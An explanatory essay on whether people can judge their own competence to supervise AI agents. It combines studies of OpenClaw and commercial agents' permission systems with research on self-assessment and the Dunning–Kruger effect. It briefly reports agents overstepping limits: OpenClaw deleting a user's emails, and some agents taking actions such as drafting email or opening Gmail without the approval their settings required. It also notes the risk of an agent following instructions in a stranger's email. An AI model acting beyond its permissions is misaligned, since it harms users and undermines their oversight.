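# Can individual users reliably assess their own competence to supervise an AI agent?

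## What does supervising an AI agent ask of a person?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, over many steps, to reach a goal a person has set. While a chatbot can answer a question about a spreadsheet, an agent can open the spreadsheet, rewrite the formulas, save the file and email it to a colleague. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses the term for systems that combine a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) with ordinary software that carries out the model's calls to outside tools, such as a browser, a mail account or a command line.

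Supervising an AI agent means choosing what to delegate, setting permissions, watching or approving actions, intervening, and checking the result. A company may split these jobs among a manager, an IT department and an auditor. A person who installs an agent at home does all of them and also decides, usually without noticing, whether they are competent to do them.

### From choosing the task to checking the result

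An accountant who wants an agent to match a month of bank payments against her company's ledger starts supervising when she words the request, because the agent will act on its own reading of it. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, describe a user who told OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to organise and archive old emails. The agent classed many of them as expired and deleted them, and by the time the user noticed, it was too late to step in. They also cite a safety audit of the same software by Chen and colleagues, which found a safety rate of 58.9% overall and zero when the user's intent was ambiguous.

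The user also has to set the agent's permissions, which determine what it may read, change, send or run. No setting is right for everyone. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that allows passport details to go only to a recognised airline's website. The rule is too strict for a traveller who books through a specialist agency, and too loose for one who never wants to share the details. So the user has to work out the right setting, and can get it wrong without knowing. Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, reports a warning from Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that people can give an agent more authority than they realise. One of his examples is an agent that visits a restaurant's booking page while it has access to a calendar full of personal information.

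While the agent works, it may show an approval prompt, which requires the user to allow or refuse a single action before the agent takes it. Under auto-approval, the agent acts without asking about each action, though in some products a second AI model reviews the actions instead. Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 and found that they tended towards two extremes. Either the user faced frequent prompts, which people tend to approve with little scrutiny once there are too many, or automatic review took over and the user could barely see or steer it. Anthropic's Claude chatbot, set to "Needs approval", sometimes acted without asking, such as when creating an email draft. OpenAI's Codex left automatic review off by default, but once the user switched it on, it covered every tool in the session. ChatGPT's agent mode, which drives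 a remote browser, opened Gmail without a permission step. Users of these products could therefore misjudge how much supervising they were doing even if they judged their own skill accurately.

Intervening means stopping a run, undoing a step or withdrawing access. Whether a user can do these things depends partly on the software. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to permanently revoke access to a folder once the user had granted it.

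Then the accountant checks the result. Some mistakes are obvious because the script crashes or the totals disagree. A silent defect is a mistake that causes no visible failure and passes the user's checks. Suppose two customers paid the same amount and the script matched each payment to the other customer's invoice. The totals would still agree, but both customers' accounts would be wrong.

### Why competence depends on the task

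Competence to supervise an AI agent is the ability to catch and correct the mistakes that matter when a given agent does a given task. It depends on the task as well as the person, so we can't judge whether someone is competent without knowing the task.

The accountant can probably check the reconciliation. She knows what a normal list of unmatched items looks like, and she will compare a few matched items with their invoices. But if the agent asks for a login to the server that holds the ledger, she also needs to know whether that login can alter records or only read them, and whether the script will leave the password in a file that other people can open. Her training doesn't help with either question. A systems administrator could answer both quickly but might well miss the swapped invoices.

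What supervision requires also depends on the agent and the stakes. If the agent drafts ledger entries for her to post, rather than posting them itself, she has a last chance to catch each mistake. The stakes determine which mistakes are ones "that matter". A misfiled receipt is tolerable in a household budget but may not be in a tax return.

Some of the checking is hard even for specialised tools. OpenClaw users can extend their agent with downloadable add-ons called skills. Zheng and colleagues cite a study that used three automatic scanners to look for threats in 67,453 skills submitted to the project's marketplace. Of the skills that any scanner flagged, over 80% were flagged by only one, and just 0.69% by all three. Zheng and colleagues advise non-technical users to run an automatic check and also to look for warning signs themselves, such as a timer that requests access to the camera.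 This advice is sensible, but it is difficult to see how an ordinary user would find out whether they were following it well.

### Three judgements people make about themselves

Self-assessment is a person's estimate of their own ability or performance, made before or after a task. People who run agents assess themselves at several points, and these judgements are easy to confuse with one another.

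When people install an agent or connect it to their email, they make a general judgement that they can handle the tool. This judgement is hard to score as right or wrong because it isn't about a particular task. An accountant, for example, may be able to supervise an agent that reconciles accounts but not one that works on a server.

Before the work begins, people judge whether they could tell if the agent got a particular task wrong. They use that judgment to decide what to delegate and how far to trust auto-approval. A researcher can test it by giving the person faulty work of the same kind and counting the faults they find.

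After checking the agent's work, the person must judge whether they checked it well enough, and that judgment decides whether the work goes out. They are judging their performance on this one task, which can fall short of their ability for reasons such as tiredness or a deadline. Our accountant might underestimate her general skill with technology, correctly believe that she can spot a bad reconciliation, and wrongly believe, late on a Friday afternoon, that she has checked this one properly.

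Evidence about one of these judgements is fairly weak evidence about the others. People who rate their computer skills accurately in a survey may still approve a bad script.

### Being sure and being right

Suppose a user reviews ten pieces of agent work and is, on average, 90% sure that each one is right, but only six are. The user's bias is their average confidence minus the share of pieces that are right, or 0.90 − 0.60 = +0.30. A positive bias means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence.

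Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of cases in which the person is right. It is measured separately at each level of confidence, so about 70% of the things a well-calibrated person is 70% sure of are true. Average confidence can equal accuracy even when calibration is bad. Suppose someone is 100% sure that each of five pieces of work is correct and 20% sure of each of another five, and three in each group are correct. Their average confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so their bias is zero, but their confidence is off by 40 points at both levels.

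The user with the 30-point gap may or may not have been less sure of the four bad pieces than of the good ones. That depends on their discrimination, which is how well a person's confidence separates the cases they got right from those they got wrong. The table compares three imaginary users, each with the same six good pieces and four bad ones. In the last column, each user has time to reopen four pieces and picks the ones they feel least sure of.

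| User | Confidence in the six good pieces | Confidence in the four bad pieces | Bias | Bad pieces among the four reopened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 90% | +30 points | 1.6 on average (a random pick) |
| Ben | 98% | 78% | +30 points | 4 |
| Cleo | 60% | 60% | 0 | 1.6 on average (a random pick) |

Ana and Ben are equally overconfident, but Ben is less sure of the work that is actually wrong. Cleo has no bias and perfect calibration, but can't tell which pieces of work are wrong. Cleo would do well at deciding whether to switch on auto-approval, because that depends on how often the work is wrong overall. Ben's kind of self-knowledge is more useful for deciding what to recheck, provided that Ben acts on it. Being 78% sure feels like being fairly sure, and if Ben rechecks only work rated below 70%, all four mistakes will go out uncorrected.

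### OpenClaw and the user's own word

Access to OpenClaw has depended only on the general judgement. The agent runs on the user's own device, takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and can read and write files, run commands and install add-ons. The programmer Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reports that it had about 388,000 stars, the bookmarks that people leave on software they like, by late August 2026. IMDA (2026), Singapore's regulator for information technology and media, says a key reason for OpenClaw's popularity is that it is easy to use out of the box.

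Earlier versions of OpenClaw's setup program displayed a security warning that included the line "If you're not comfortable with basic security and access control, don't run OpenClaw." It advised such people to get help from someone experienced before they enabled tools or exposed the agent to the internet. The program then asked users to confirm that they understood the software to be powerful and inherently risky, with "No" preselected. Anyone who changed the answer to "yes" could continue, and nothing in the procedure tested whether they knew what access control was. In another version of the warning, OpenClaw's developers replaced "basic security" with "security hardening", a more demanding standard. They still left users to decide whether they met it, although a person needs a rough idea of what access control involves to know that they are uncomfortable with it.

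The project has since come to rely more on its settings. OpenClaw's *Onboarding reference* describes a simpler step for people who install from the command line, who must confirm that agents are powerful and that full system access is risky, or setup ends. For Mac users, OpenClaw's *Onboarding (macOS app)* describes an automatic first run, in which the app prepares itself, connects to an AI model and tests the connection. The security notice appears among the instructions for manual setup. According to OpenClaw's *Security* page, the software ships with conservative defaults, users who keep to them are "in good shape", and one command shows whether a setup has drifted. Newcomers therefore need less self-knowledge to get started, but they face the difficult judgement later, when they want the agent to do something the defaults prevent and have to decide whether loosening them is a bad idea.

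Zheng and colleagues describe non-technical people, such as students and office workers, as an increasingly large and underserved part of the OpenClaw community, but they offer no survey or count. The claim is plausible because people operate the program by chat message, but it is an impression and can't support an estimate.

Zheng and colleagues and Shea-Blymyer differ on what such people can manage. Shea-Blymyer told Goldman that the security problems are complex and technical, that most average users are unlikely to understand them fully, and that for now the average user might want to stay away. Zheng and colleagues think plain instructions can help a lot. They offer seven steps, including running the agent under a limited account, backing up files first and requiring confirmation before risky operations. If the action on the screen differs from what the user asked for, the user should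 cancel it. That works for a user who can tell that it differs, which is most of the difficulty when the action is a line of shell commands. Zheng and colleagues leave future studies to measure whether people adopt the steps and whether the steps work.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

No single level of accuracy makes a self-assessment reliable. Suppose that delegating a job to an agent saves a user $20 worth of time, and that an uncaught mistake costs some amount that varies by job. Delegating pays, on average, when the chance of an uncaught mistake multiplied by its cost is less than $20. The user who is 90% sure that no mistake will go uncaught puts that chance at 10%, when it is actually 40%.

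If an uncaught mistake costs $30, the user expects to lose $3 a job but actually loses $12 on average. Both are below $20, so delegating is the right choice despite the 30-point error. If the mistake costs $100, the user expects to lose $10 a job but actually loses $40, so the same error leads them to delegate when they shouldn't.

If a mistake costs $10,000, delegation is worthwhile only when the chance of one is below 0.2%. A much more careful user might put that chance at 0.1% when it is really 1%. This user expects to lose $10 a job but loses $100 on average, because of a misjudgement of less than one percentage point. Few people could tell by introspection whether they were 99.9% or 99% reliable at anything.

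How accurate a self-assessment must be to count as reliable depends on how much harm a wrong one would do. The same person can be a reliable judge of their fitness to supervise an agent that drafts packing lists and an unreliable one when the agent runs the payroll. Users can also partly control the harm. With a backup, a deleted folder means ten lost minutes, and a limited account keeps a mistake from affecting the rest of the machine, so a user who takes both precautions doesn't need to judge their own competence as accurately.

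## How accurately do people judge their own abilities?

Psychologists have long compared people's ratings of their own abilities with test scores, grades and supervisors' opinions. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of earlier studies), most of which covered one area, such as school work, sport or memory. The data cover more than 330,000 people, according to Iowa State University (2014), though Zell and Krizan couldn't tell how many of them appeared in more than one meta-analysis.

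Across a set of meta-analyses, the average correlation between self-rating and measured performance was 0.29. A correlation of 1 would mean that self-ratings rise in exact step with skill, and 0 would mean no such relationship. Self-ratings therefore account for about 8% of the variation in measured skill (0.29 squared). All but one of the meta-analyses found correlations between 0.09 and 0.39, and the exception was language competence, at 0.63. More recently, *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Patzl, Oberleiter and Pietschnig, 2024) found a similar correlation of 0.30 between self-assessed and tested intelligence, using 115 samples and 36,833 people.

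Even doctors, who have years of training and whose patients suffer if they misjudge themselves, often rate themselves in ways that don't match their measured competence. In *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence*, Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues (2006) searched for studies comparing physicians' self-ratings with an external measure, such as an exam, a simulated patient or an audit of their records. Of 725 articles, 17 qualified, and these contained 20 comparisons. Seven showed a positive association, while the other 13 showed little or no association, or an inverse one.

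In some studies, medical workers judged their own skills poorly. In one, 93 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants injected a simulated knee, and the more confident ones tended to do slightly worse (a correlation of −0.25). In another, newly qualified Australian doctors performed routine procedures in front of assessors. *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) reports that all of them thought they could draw blood well enough to teach it, but only 10% of their tutors agreed. The tutors thought nearly half of the doctors still needed supervision.

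But the 13-to-7 count probably makes doctors look worse at judging themselves than they are. The median study in the review had 50 participants, and a study of that size has only about an even chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.29. So we'd expect roughly these mixed results if doctors judged themselves about as well as everyone else does. The meta-analysis of medical skills in Zell and Krizan's collection found a low but positive correlation of 0.22.

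### What a correlation of 0.29 means for self-screening

Suppose OpenClaw's developers asked people to rate their own security skill during setup, and admitted only the half who gave themselves the highest ratings. Some of the people they admitted would still have below-median skill. If skill and self-rating are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and they are related in a straight line) with correlation r, the share is

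1/2 − arcsin(r)/π

with the angle in radians. To see why, plot each person as a point, with self-rating running across and skill running up, both measured from the median. Then rescale the plot so that the cloud of points becomes round. The confident half of the population now fills half of the circle, an angle of π. The people in that half with below-median skill fill a wedge whose angle is π/2 − arcsin(r), and dividing the wedge by the half-circle gives the formula.

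| Correlation | Where it comes from | Share of the confident half with below-median skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Self-ratings unrelated to skill | 50% |
| 0.09 | Nonverbal skills, the lowest result in Zell and Krizan | 47% |
| 0.29 | Zell and Krizan's average | 41% |
| 0.60 | Slightly below their result for language competence | 30% |
| 0.90 | Far above any of their results | 14% |

At the average correlation, self-screening raises the proportion of above-median people only modestly, from 50% to 59%.

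A stricter rule doesn't solve the problem. If the developers admitted only the fifth of people who rate themselves highest, about 34% of those admitted would still have below-median skill, and the rule would exclude nearly three-quarters of the people with above-median skill. Some tasks also need more than median skill. If only the best fifth of people are skilled enough for a task, nearly three-quarters of the half who rate themselves highest are not.

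These figures assume that skill follows a bell curve, which isn't always true, and that the correlation in Zell and Krizan's samples holds for people who install agents, for whom it could be higher or lower. Tests are also imperfect measures of skill, which lowers the measured correlation. In the ten meta-analyses that reported correlations with and without a correction for measurement error, the correction raised the average from 0.27 to 0.35. Using 0.35 in the formula changes the result only slightly, from 41% to 39%.

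The more serious problem is that users judge for themselves whether they are good enough, each by their own standard, so the share who qualify isn't fixed at half. If everyone overrated their skill by the same amount, the correlation would stay at 0.29, but more people would meet their own standard. As Zell and Krizan point out, a correlation can't show whether people rate themselves too high or too low. We need a different kind of study to measure that.

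### Three forms of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, argue that researchers had been using "overconfidence" for three different errors. Overestimation means thinking you did better than you did. Overplacement means thinking you rank higher relative to other people than you do. Overprecision means being too sure that your belief is accurate, for example by giving too narrow a range for your score.

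Overestimation matters most for someone deciding whether to supervise an agent, because the decision depends on how many mistakes they will miss. Overplacement should hardly matter, since the best of a group of novices may still be unable to read the script. It does matter when a warning is aimed at a type of person, such as Shea-Blymyer's suggestion that the average user might want to stay away from OpenClaw, because readers then have to decide whether they are average. Overprecision is most dangerous when the stakes are high. Someone who thinks they miss 1% of payroll mistakes, and is sure it's no more than 2%, will see no reason to pay for a second check.

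Moore and Healy measured all three errors in 82 people at Carnegie Mellon University, who each took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes: six easy, six medium and six hard. Before and after each quiz, participants gave a probability for every score from 0 to 10, for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. They earned more money when these probabilities were accurate.

| Quiz | Average score | Average score people thought they had got | Overestimation | Overplacement |
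|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

People overestimated their scores on hard quizzes and underestimated them on easy ones, which is known as the hard–easy effect. Overplacement, the tendency to rank oneself too high relative to others, showed the opposite pattern, with people ranking themselves too low on hard quizzes and too high on easy ones. So a user who thinks they are less skilled than experts may still overestimate how many of an agent's mistakes they catch.

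Moore and Healy's explanation doesn't need vanity. After a quiz, people have an expectation from beforehand and a rough impression of how it went, and they settle somewhere between the two:

estimated score = a × prior expectation + (1 − a) × impression

The weight a lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the impression is less reliable. If a = 0.2, someone who expected to score 5 but accurately senses that they scored 1 will estimate 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, which is too high. If they score 9 and also accurately sense it, they will estimate 8.2, which is too low. The real errors were smaller on easy quizzes than on hard ones, probably because people usually know when they have answered an easy question correctly.

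When users check work they barely understand, such as a shell script they don't follow, they get a very unreliable impression of how well the check went. Their estimate will stay close to what they expected before they opened the file, so users who expected to cope will think they did.

Overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty. Participants' 90% ranges contained the true score only 73% of the time, though seeing the quiz raised the figure from 55% to 86%. Zell and Krizan, by contrast, found almost no difference between self-ratings made before a task (0.27) and after it (0.29). The results probably differ because Moore and Healy's participants didn't know beforehand whether the quiz would be easy or hard. People who delegate a new kind of job to an agent are in much the same position, so they would benefit from looking at some sample output before deciding whether they can check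 it.

People apparently can't correct their self-assessments just by learning that they tend to be overconfident and adjusting downward. Li (2024) gave people tasks that included forecasting baseball, solving visual puzzles and guessing weights, and found that overestimation and overplacement weren't stable from one task to another. Overprecision might be stable, depending on how the researcher measures it. Knowing that they overrate their spelling therefore tells users little about whether they overrate their understanding of file permissions.

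### Mistakes that people cannot count

Moore and Healy's model assumes that people's impressions are right on average. That is reasonable for a trivia quiz, where people often know that they are guessing, but much less reasonable when they never see the evidence that they failed.

Dunning describes experiments that he and Deanna Caputo published in 2005 on errors of omission, the things a person should have found but didn't. In one, participants played Boggle, a game of finding words in a four-by-four grid of letters, and had three minutes for each of three puzzles. On average, they thought they had missed 18 words, but they had missed 154.

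In Caputo and Dunning's study, people's guesses about how many Boggle words they had missed bore no reliable relation to how many they had actually missed. This is more telling than their errors about the total, which are understandable because Boggle grids contain many obscure words. When people rated their own ability, they gave considerable weight to the words they had found (a regression coefficient of 0.63) and none to the words they had missed (0.00). Once they were told how many they had missed, they gave that number weight too (−0.29) and lowered their ratings. So they were willing to count missed words against themselves, but had no way of knowing about them on their own.

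Another experiment is closer to supervision. Caputo and Dunning emailed psychology graduate students descriptions of four studies and asked them to criticise the methods. They had planted flaws in the studies and varied the number. Again, the students' ratings of their own performance did not account for the flaws they had missed. When they learned about those flaws, they lowered their opinion of their methodological skills, except for the skills they used in their own research. That exception is worrying because users are most likely to trust themselves in their own field.

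The errors people miss in their own work also cluster in particular parts of a task. Dunning cites a study by Watts, Rush and Wright in which first-year nursing students dressed a wound and then watched a video of themselves alongside an instructor. The students noticed 92% of the errors their instructors saw in their use of gloves, but only 15% of those with swabs and 24% of those with cleaning solutions. Carelessness doesn't explain the difference, because careless students would have missed the glove errors too. Someone who checks an agent's work could likewise catch most mistakes of one kind but few of another, and their success with the first kind would make the whole check feel thorough.

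The accountant from the previous section has this problem with silent defects. If she finds three mismatched payments in a reconciliation, she can't tell from the review alone whether there were three or thirteen. She would need outside information, such as how many mistakes the agent usually makes in a job of that size.

### Knowing how to use something and knowing how it works

People also overrate how well they understand the things they use. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how each of 48 items worked, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that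 required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

Participants' ratings of their own understanding fell once they had tried to explain. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. This makes sense because people notice at once when they can't name a capital, but most people can picture a zipper and only discover the gaps in their understanding when they have to explain which part pushes which.

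*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. When someone trying to pair a phone with a speaker asks how it works, they want to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. This confusion is usually harmless. The accountant can check a reconciliation without knowing how a language model works.

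Someone can use an agent well without understanding how its permissions work. A person who has connected an agent to their email and received good results may still not know whether it can also forward messages, or whether it would follow instructions in a stranger's email. An easy test, based on Rozenblit and Keil's procedure, is to write down, step by step, what the agent could do with a permission before granting it. Their results suggest that many people would become less sure of themselves, but the experiment didn't test whether they would also make better decisions.

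### When people judge themselves well

People who study a foreign language judge their competence fairly well. Zell and Krizan think this is because learners get constant feedback, and a word is usually either right or wrong. People judge their nonverbal skills worst. These include telling from someone's face whether that person is lying, and people rarely find out if they were right. Weather forecasters are the classic example of good calibration. When American forecasters give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. They make the same kind of forecast repeatedly, express it as a number, and learn the result within a day or so.

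People's doubts in the moment can also be more informative than their general opinion of themselves. In Moore and Healy's experiment, participants who gave wider ranges when estimating their scores after a quiz tended to be further from their actual scores, with a correlation of 0.54. *Face matching and metacognition* reports a similar result for the task of checking whether two photographs show the same person. Participants were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, and the difference was larger among those who were better at the task. This is discrimination in the sense of the previous section, and it suggests that a person's doubt about a particular case deserves more attention than their general confidence in their ability.

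Zell and Krizan also compared conditions under which self-ratings were more or less accurate. The last column of the table applies these conditions to the accountant.

| Condition | Correlation when it holds | Correlation when it doesn't | Does it hold for the accountant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rating is about a specific ability | 0.28 | 0.18 | Yes, if she asks herself about one task |
| Performance has an objective score | 0.30 | 0.22 | For the totals, but less so for judgement calls |
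| The task is familiar | 0.32 | 0.26 | For the ledger, but not for the server login |
| The task is simple | 0.32 | 0.20 | Seldom, because agents carry out many steps |

The differences are small, and Zell and Krizan didn't test them statistically. The figures for familiarity and for simplicity rest on only two meta-analyses each. Davis and colleagues describe a study with the opposite result on specificity. Trainee doctors who had just examined a simulated patient for dementia agreed with their assessors on six of seven general ratings and on none of the 17 specific items. With only 12 trainees, the study is weak evidence, but it is a reason to treat the table with some caution. Even if every row is right, the correlation for users who meet all four conditions might still only be between 0.3 and 0.5, well below that for the language learners.

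Feedback seems to improve self-assessment the most, and researchers have tried hardest to supply it. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people detailed feedback after each session of 200 probability judgements. Their calibration improved considerably, and nearly all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to others. Davis and colleagues cite a hospital-wide programme after which staff reports of their own hand-washing matched observers' records more closely. The course that accompanied the knee-injection study improved the match between confidence and skill only marginally, and the participants remained overconfident.

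In other studies, feedback did not make people better at judging their own performance. Moore and Healy's participants learned their scores after every quiz, but their estimates did not steadily improve over 18 rounds. Simons found in *Unskilled and optimistic* that players remained overconfident when predicting their results, despite accurate feedback after each session. Forecasters may have done better because they predict rain again and again, whereas each of Moore and Healy's quizzes had a new topic or a new level of difficulty. If so, a user who gives an agent the same reconciliation every month is more likely to learn their own limits than one who gives it a different task every day.

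Even the accountant who does a monthly reconciliation gets feedback that leaves out the mistakes nobody finds. Suppose the agent makes ten mistakes over a year. She catches six, a customer complains about a seventh, and nobody notices the other three. She thinks she has caught six out of seven, or 86%, when she has actually caught six out of ten, or 60%. Another year with the same results will make her more confident in the wrong figure.

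## Are the least skilled also the least aware?

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the claim that people with low skill in an area overestimate themselves most because they lack the skill needed to see their errors. If this is true, the people who most need warnings like OpenClaw's, which told people who weren't comfortable with basic security not to run the software, would be the most likely to think the warnings didn't apply to them. Low scorers do overestimate themselves most when researchers plot the data in the usual way. But psychologists and statisticians have argued since at least 2002 about how much of that pattern comes from the way the data is plotted, and whether the explanation is right.

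### The 1999 experiments

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, reported four studies of Cornell University undergraduates. In the first, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers scored them on how closely they agreed with seven professional comedians. The researchers excluded an eighth comedian, who agreed with none of the others. The other studies used 20 logical reasoning questions, 20 grammar questions and ten logic puzzles. Students also estimated their percentile rank among their peers, where 50 meant exactly average, and, in every study except the one on jokes, how many questions they had got right.

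Kruger and Dunning then sorted the students into quarters by score and plotted each quarter's average actual rank beside its average self-rating. The actual ranks rose steeply because the quarters were sorted by score, but the self-ratings barely rose. Averaged over the four studies, students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile and rated their ability at the 62nd. Students in the top quarter ranked themselves too low. On the grammar test, they scored at the 89th percentile and guessed the 70th.

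The least skilled students mostly gave lower estimates of their own scores than the most skilled students did, although the effect is often taken to mean that incompetent people are more confident than experts. On the 20-question grammar test, the bottom quarter thought they had 12.9 questions right (they had 9.2), and the top quarter thought they had 16.9. The logical reasoning test was an exception, with estimates of 14.2 in the bottom quarter and 14.0 in the top, but those groups contained only 11 and 13 people.

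Kruger and Dunning explained the pattern by a "dual burden". The knowledge that lets someone write a grammatical sentence also lets them recognise one, so a person without it makes mistakes and can't see them. To test this, they invited the top and bottom quarters from the grammar study back to grade five other students' tests. The top quarter's grades correlated at 0.66 with the true scores, and the bottom quarter's at 0.37. The top students then raised their opinion of their own performance, but the bottom students didn't lower theirs, even though they had seen better work than their own. This part of the paper is the closest to supervising an agent, because the students were checking somebody else's work.

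The fourth study was meant to show cause and effect. It gave 140 students a test made up of card puzzles. In each puzzle, they saw four cards and a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other", and chose which cards they would have to turn over to test the rule. After the test, half read a short guide to solving such puzzles and the other half did an unrelated task. All the students then marked each of their own answers right or wrong.

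The bottom quarter of participants solved an average of 0.3 out of ten puzzles but thought they had solved 5.5. Those who read the guide lowered their estimate from 5.3 to 1.0, while those who didn't read it raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

Kruger and Dunning argued that a statistical quirk couldn't produce this result, because the students received the guide after the test and their scores didn't change. They were right, and the study does show that people can recognise old mistakes once they learn the subject. But the guide taught the method for the same puzzles the students had just attempted, so it was close to an answer key.

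The measure of self-knowledge is also a problem. It counted how many of their ten answers students correctly judged to be right or wrong. Someone who always believes their own answers would score 10 after solving every puzzle and 0 after solving none, even though their self-knowledge is the same in both cases. Students in the top quarter all solved every puzzle, so feeling sure was enough for them to do well on this measure.

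### How noise can draw the same plot

When two measures are imperfectly correlated, people who are extreme on one are, on average, less extreme on the other (regression to the mean). Kruger and Dunning selected students with very low scores, so those students' self-ratings were bound to be less extreme than their scores.

To see how much this matters, suppose that nobody is biased and that everyone judges themselves equally badly. Skill and self-rating both follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is 0.3, about the average that researchers find. The bottom quarter's scores then lie, on average, 1.27 standard deviations below the mean, and their self-ratings lie only 0.3 × 1.27 = 0.38 standard deviations below it. To turn this into percentiles, we have to allow for the wide scatter of individual self-ratings. A person whose score is z standard deviations from the mean will, on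 average, place themselves at the percentile

Φ(rz / √(2 − r²))

where r is the correlation and Φ converts standard deviations into percentiles. With r = 0.3 and z = −1.27, the answer is about the 39th percentile. The bottom quarter's true average is 12.5, so they overrate themselves by about 27 points even though nobody in this example is biased or has a special blind spot.

Kruger and Dunning anticipated this objection and replied that regression should make the top quarter's self-ratings too low by as much as it makes the bottom quarter's too high, whereas their bottom quarter was nearly four times as far off as the top. But people at all levels of skill tend to rate themselves above average. In the four studies, students' average self-placement ranged from the 61st to the 71st percentile. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller combined this tendency with regression in 2002. The last column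 below does the same by adding 15 points to everyone's self-rating.

| Quarter by score | Actual average percentile | Self-placement from noise alone | Self-placement from noise plus 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 39 | 54 |
| Second | 37.5 | 47 | 62 |
| Third | 62.5 | 53 | 68 |
| Top | 87.5 | 61 | 76 |

The bottom quarter now places itself about 42 points too high and the top quarter about 12 points too low. The real students in the bottom and top quarters placed themselves at the 53rd and 79th percentiles on the card puzzles, and at the 61st and 70th on grammar. Most of the famous plot therefore appears without any dual burden, so we can't tell from the plot whether there is one.

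Asking people to rank themselves also makes the gap look bigger. As Scientific American points out, the bottom quarter averages the 12.5th percentile by definition, so if everyone in it claimed to be average, they would be off by 37.5 points on average. In *Overconfidence in ability to discern cancer misinformation*, the lowest-scoring quarter put themselves around the 60th percentile, which is the classic result. But when participants estimated how many items they had judged correctly, the median person guessed one too few.

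### Separating bad luck from bad judgement

Some of the noise is luck in the test. A student who gets an unlucky set of questions can drop into the bottom quarter with a sensible estimate of their ability, and so looks overconfident. The usual analysis makes this worse by using the same score twice, first to decide who is unskilled and then to calculate how far they overestimated themselves.

One solution is to measure skill on a separate set of trials. *Skill and self-knowledge* did this and found that less skilled people still overestimated themselves more. The correlation between skill and overestimation was −0.43 when people estimated their performance directly and −0.57 when they ranked themselves. The paper then separated how much performance and self-insight each contributed to this relationship. Nearly all of it came from performance, while self-insight contributed a negligible amount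 or worked slightly in the opposite direction. Low scorers overestimated mainly because their scores were low, which is what we'd expect if everyone guessed about the same score.

Feld and colleagues sorted students by their grades in earlier courses instead of by the exam they were predicting, and the effect became smaller but survived. A reply in The Psychologist from the original researchers' side cites this work and reports that the effect also remains robust after corrections for unreliable tests. I think luck in the test is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but ruling it out doesn't establish a dual burden, because people's self-ratings are still noisy.

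In 2020, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski tried a different approach with 929 people, who took an intelligence test and estimated their own intelligence. If low ability makes people bad at judging themselves, the estimates of less able people should be more scattered around the trend line than those of able people. They found no significant unevenness in the scatter (heteroscedasticity). Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, argues that this result probably came from how they converted self-ratings into IQ points. They spaced the points evenly along the rating scale, although IQ follows a bell curve. On a bell curve, moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile adds about 4 IQ points, while moving from the 89th to the 99th adds about 16. Even spacing can therefore reduce the scatter at the ends of the scale, where researchers would need to detect it.

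*Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure, 2025) did find the effect when it applied the same kind of analysis to a nationally representative British birth cohort. It combined 18 ability tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16, so one bad day of testing would have made little difference. Males tended to overestimate themselves relative to females, but the Dunning–Kruger effect didn't differ by gender. The self-ratings came from questions at ages 10 and 16 about school performance and being clever, so they are a better guide to people's general opinion of themselves than to whether they would notice a particular mistake.

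The ends of the scale can also create the pattern. A student who usually scores 95 out of 100 has little room to guess too high and plenty of room to guess too low, and the reverse is true near zero. In Magnus and Peresetsky's *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (2022), 665 students in Moscow predicted their grade halfway through a statistics exam and earned a bonus point if they came within three points. They weren't overconfident on average (they predicted 38.6 and scored 39.8), but the weak students guessed too high and the strong ones too low. A model that gave everyone the same random error and kept predictions within the scale reproduced this pattern almost perfectly.

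Magnus and Peresetsky conclude that the effect needs no psychological explanation, but their results don't establish this. With their standard estimate of the random error, about 13 points, the curve didn't fit the data for stronger students, though few students scored that high. They needed an error of about 30 points to get the near-perfect match. Even a good match would show only that noise could produce the curve, and a real difference in self-insight might produce a similar one.

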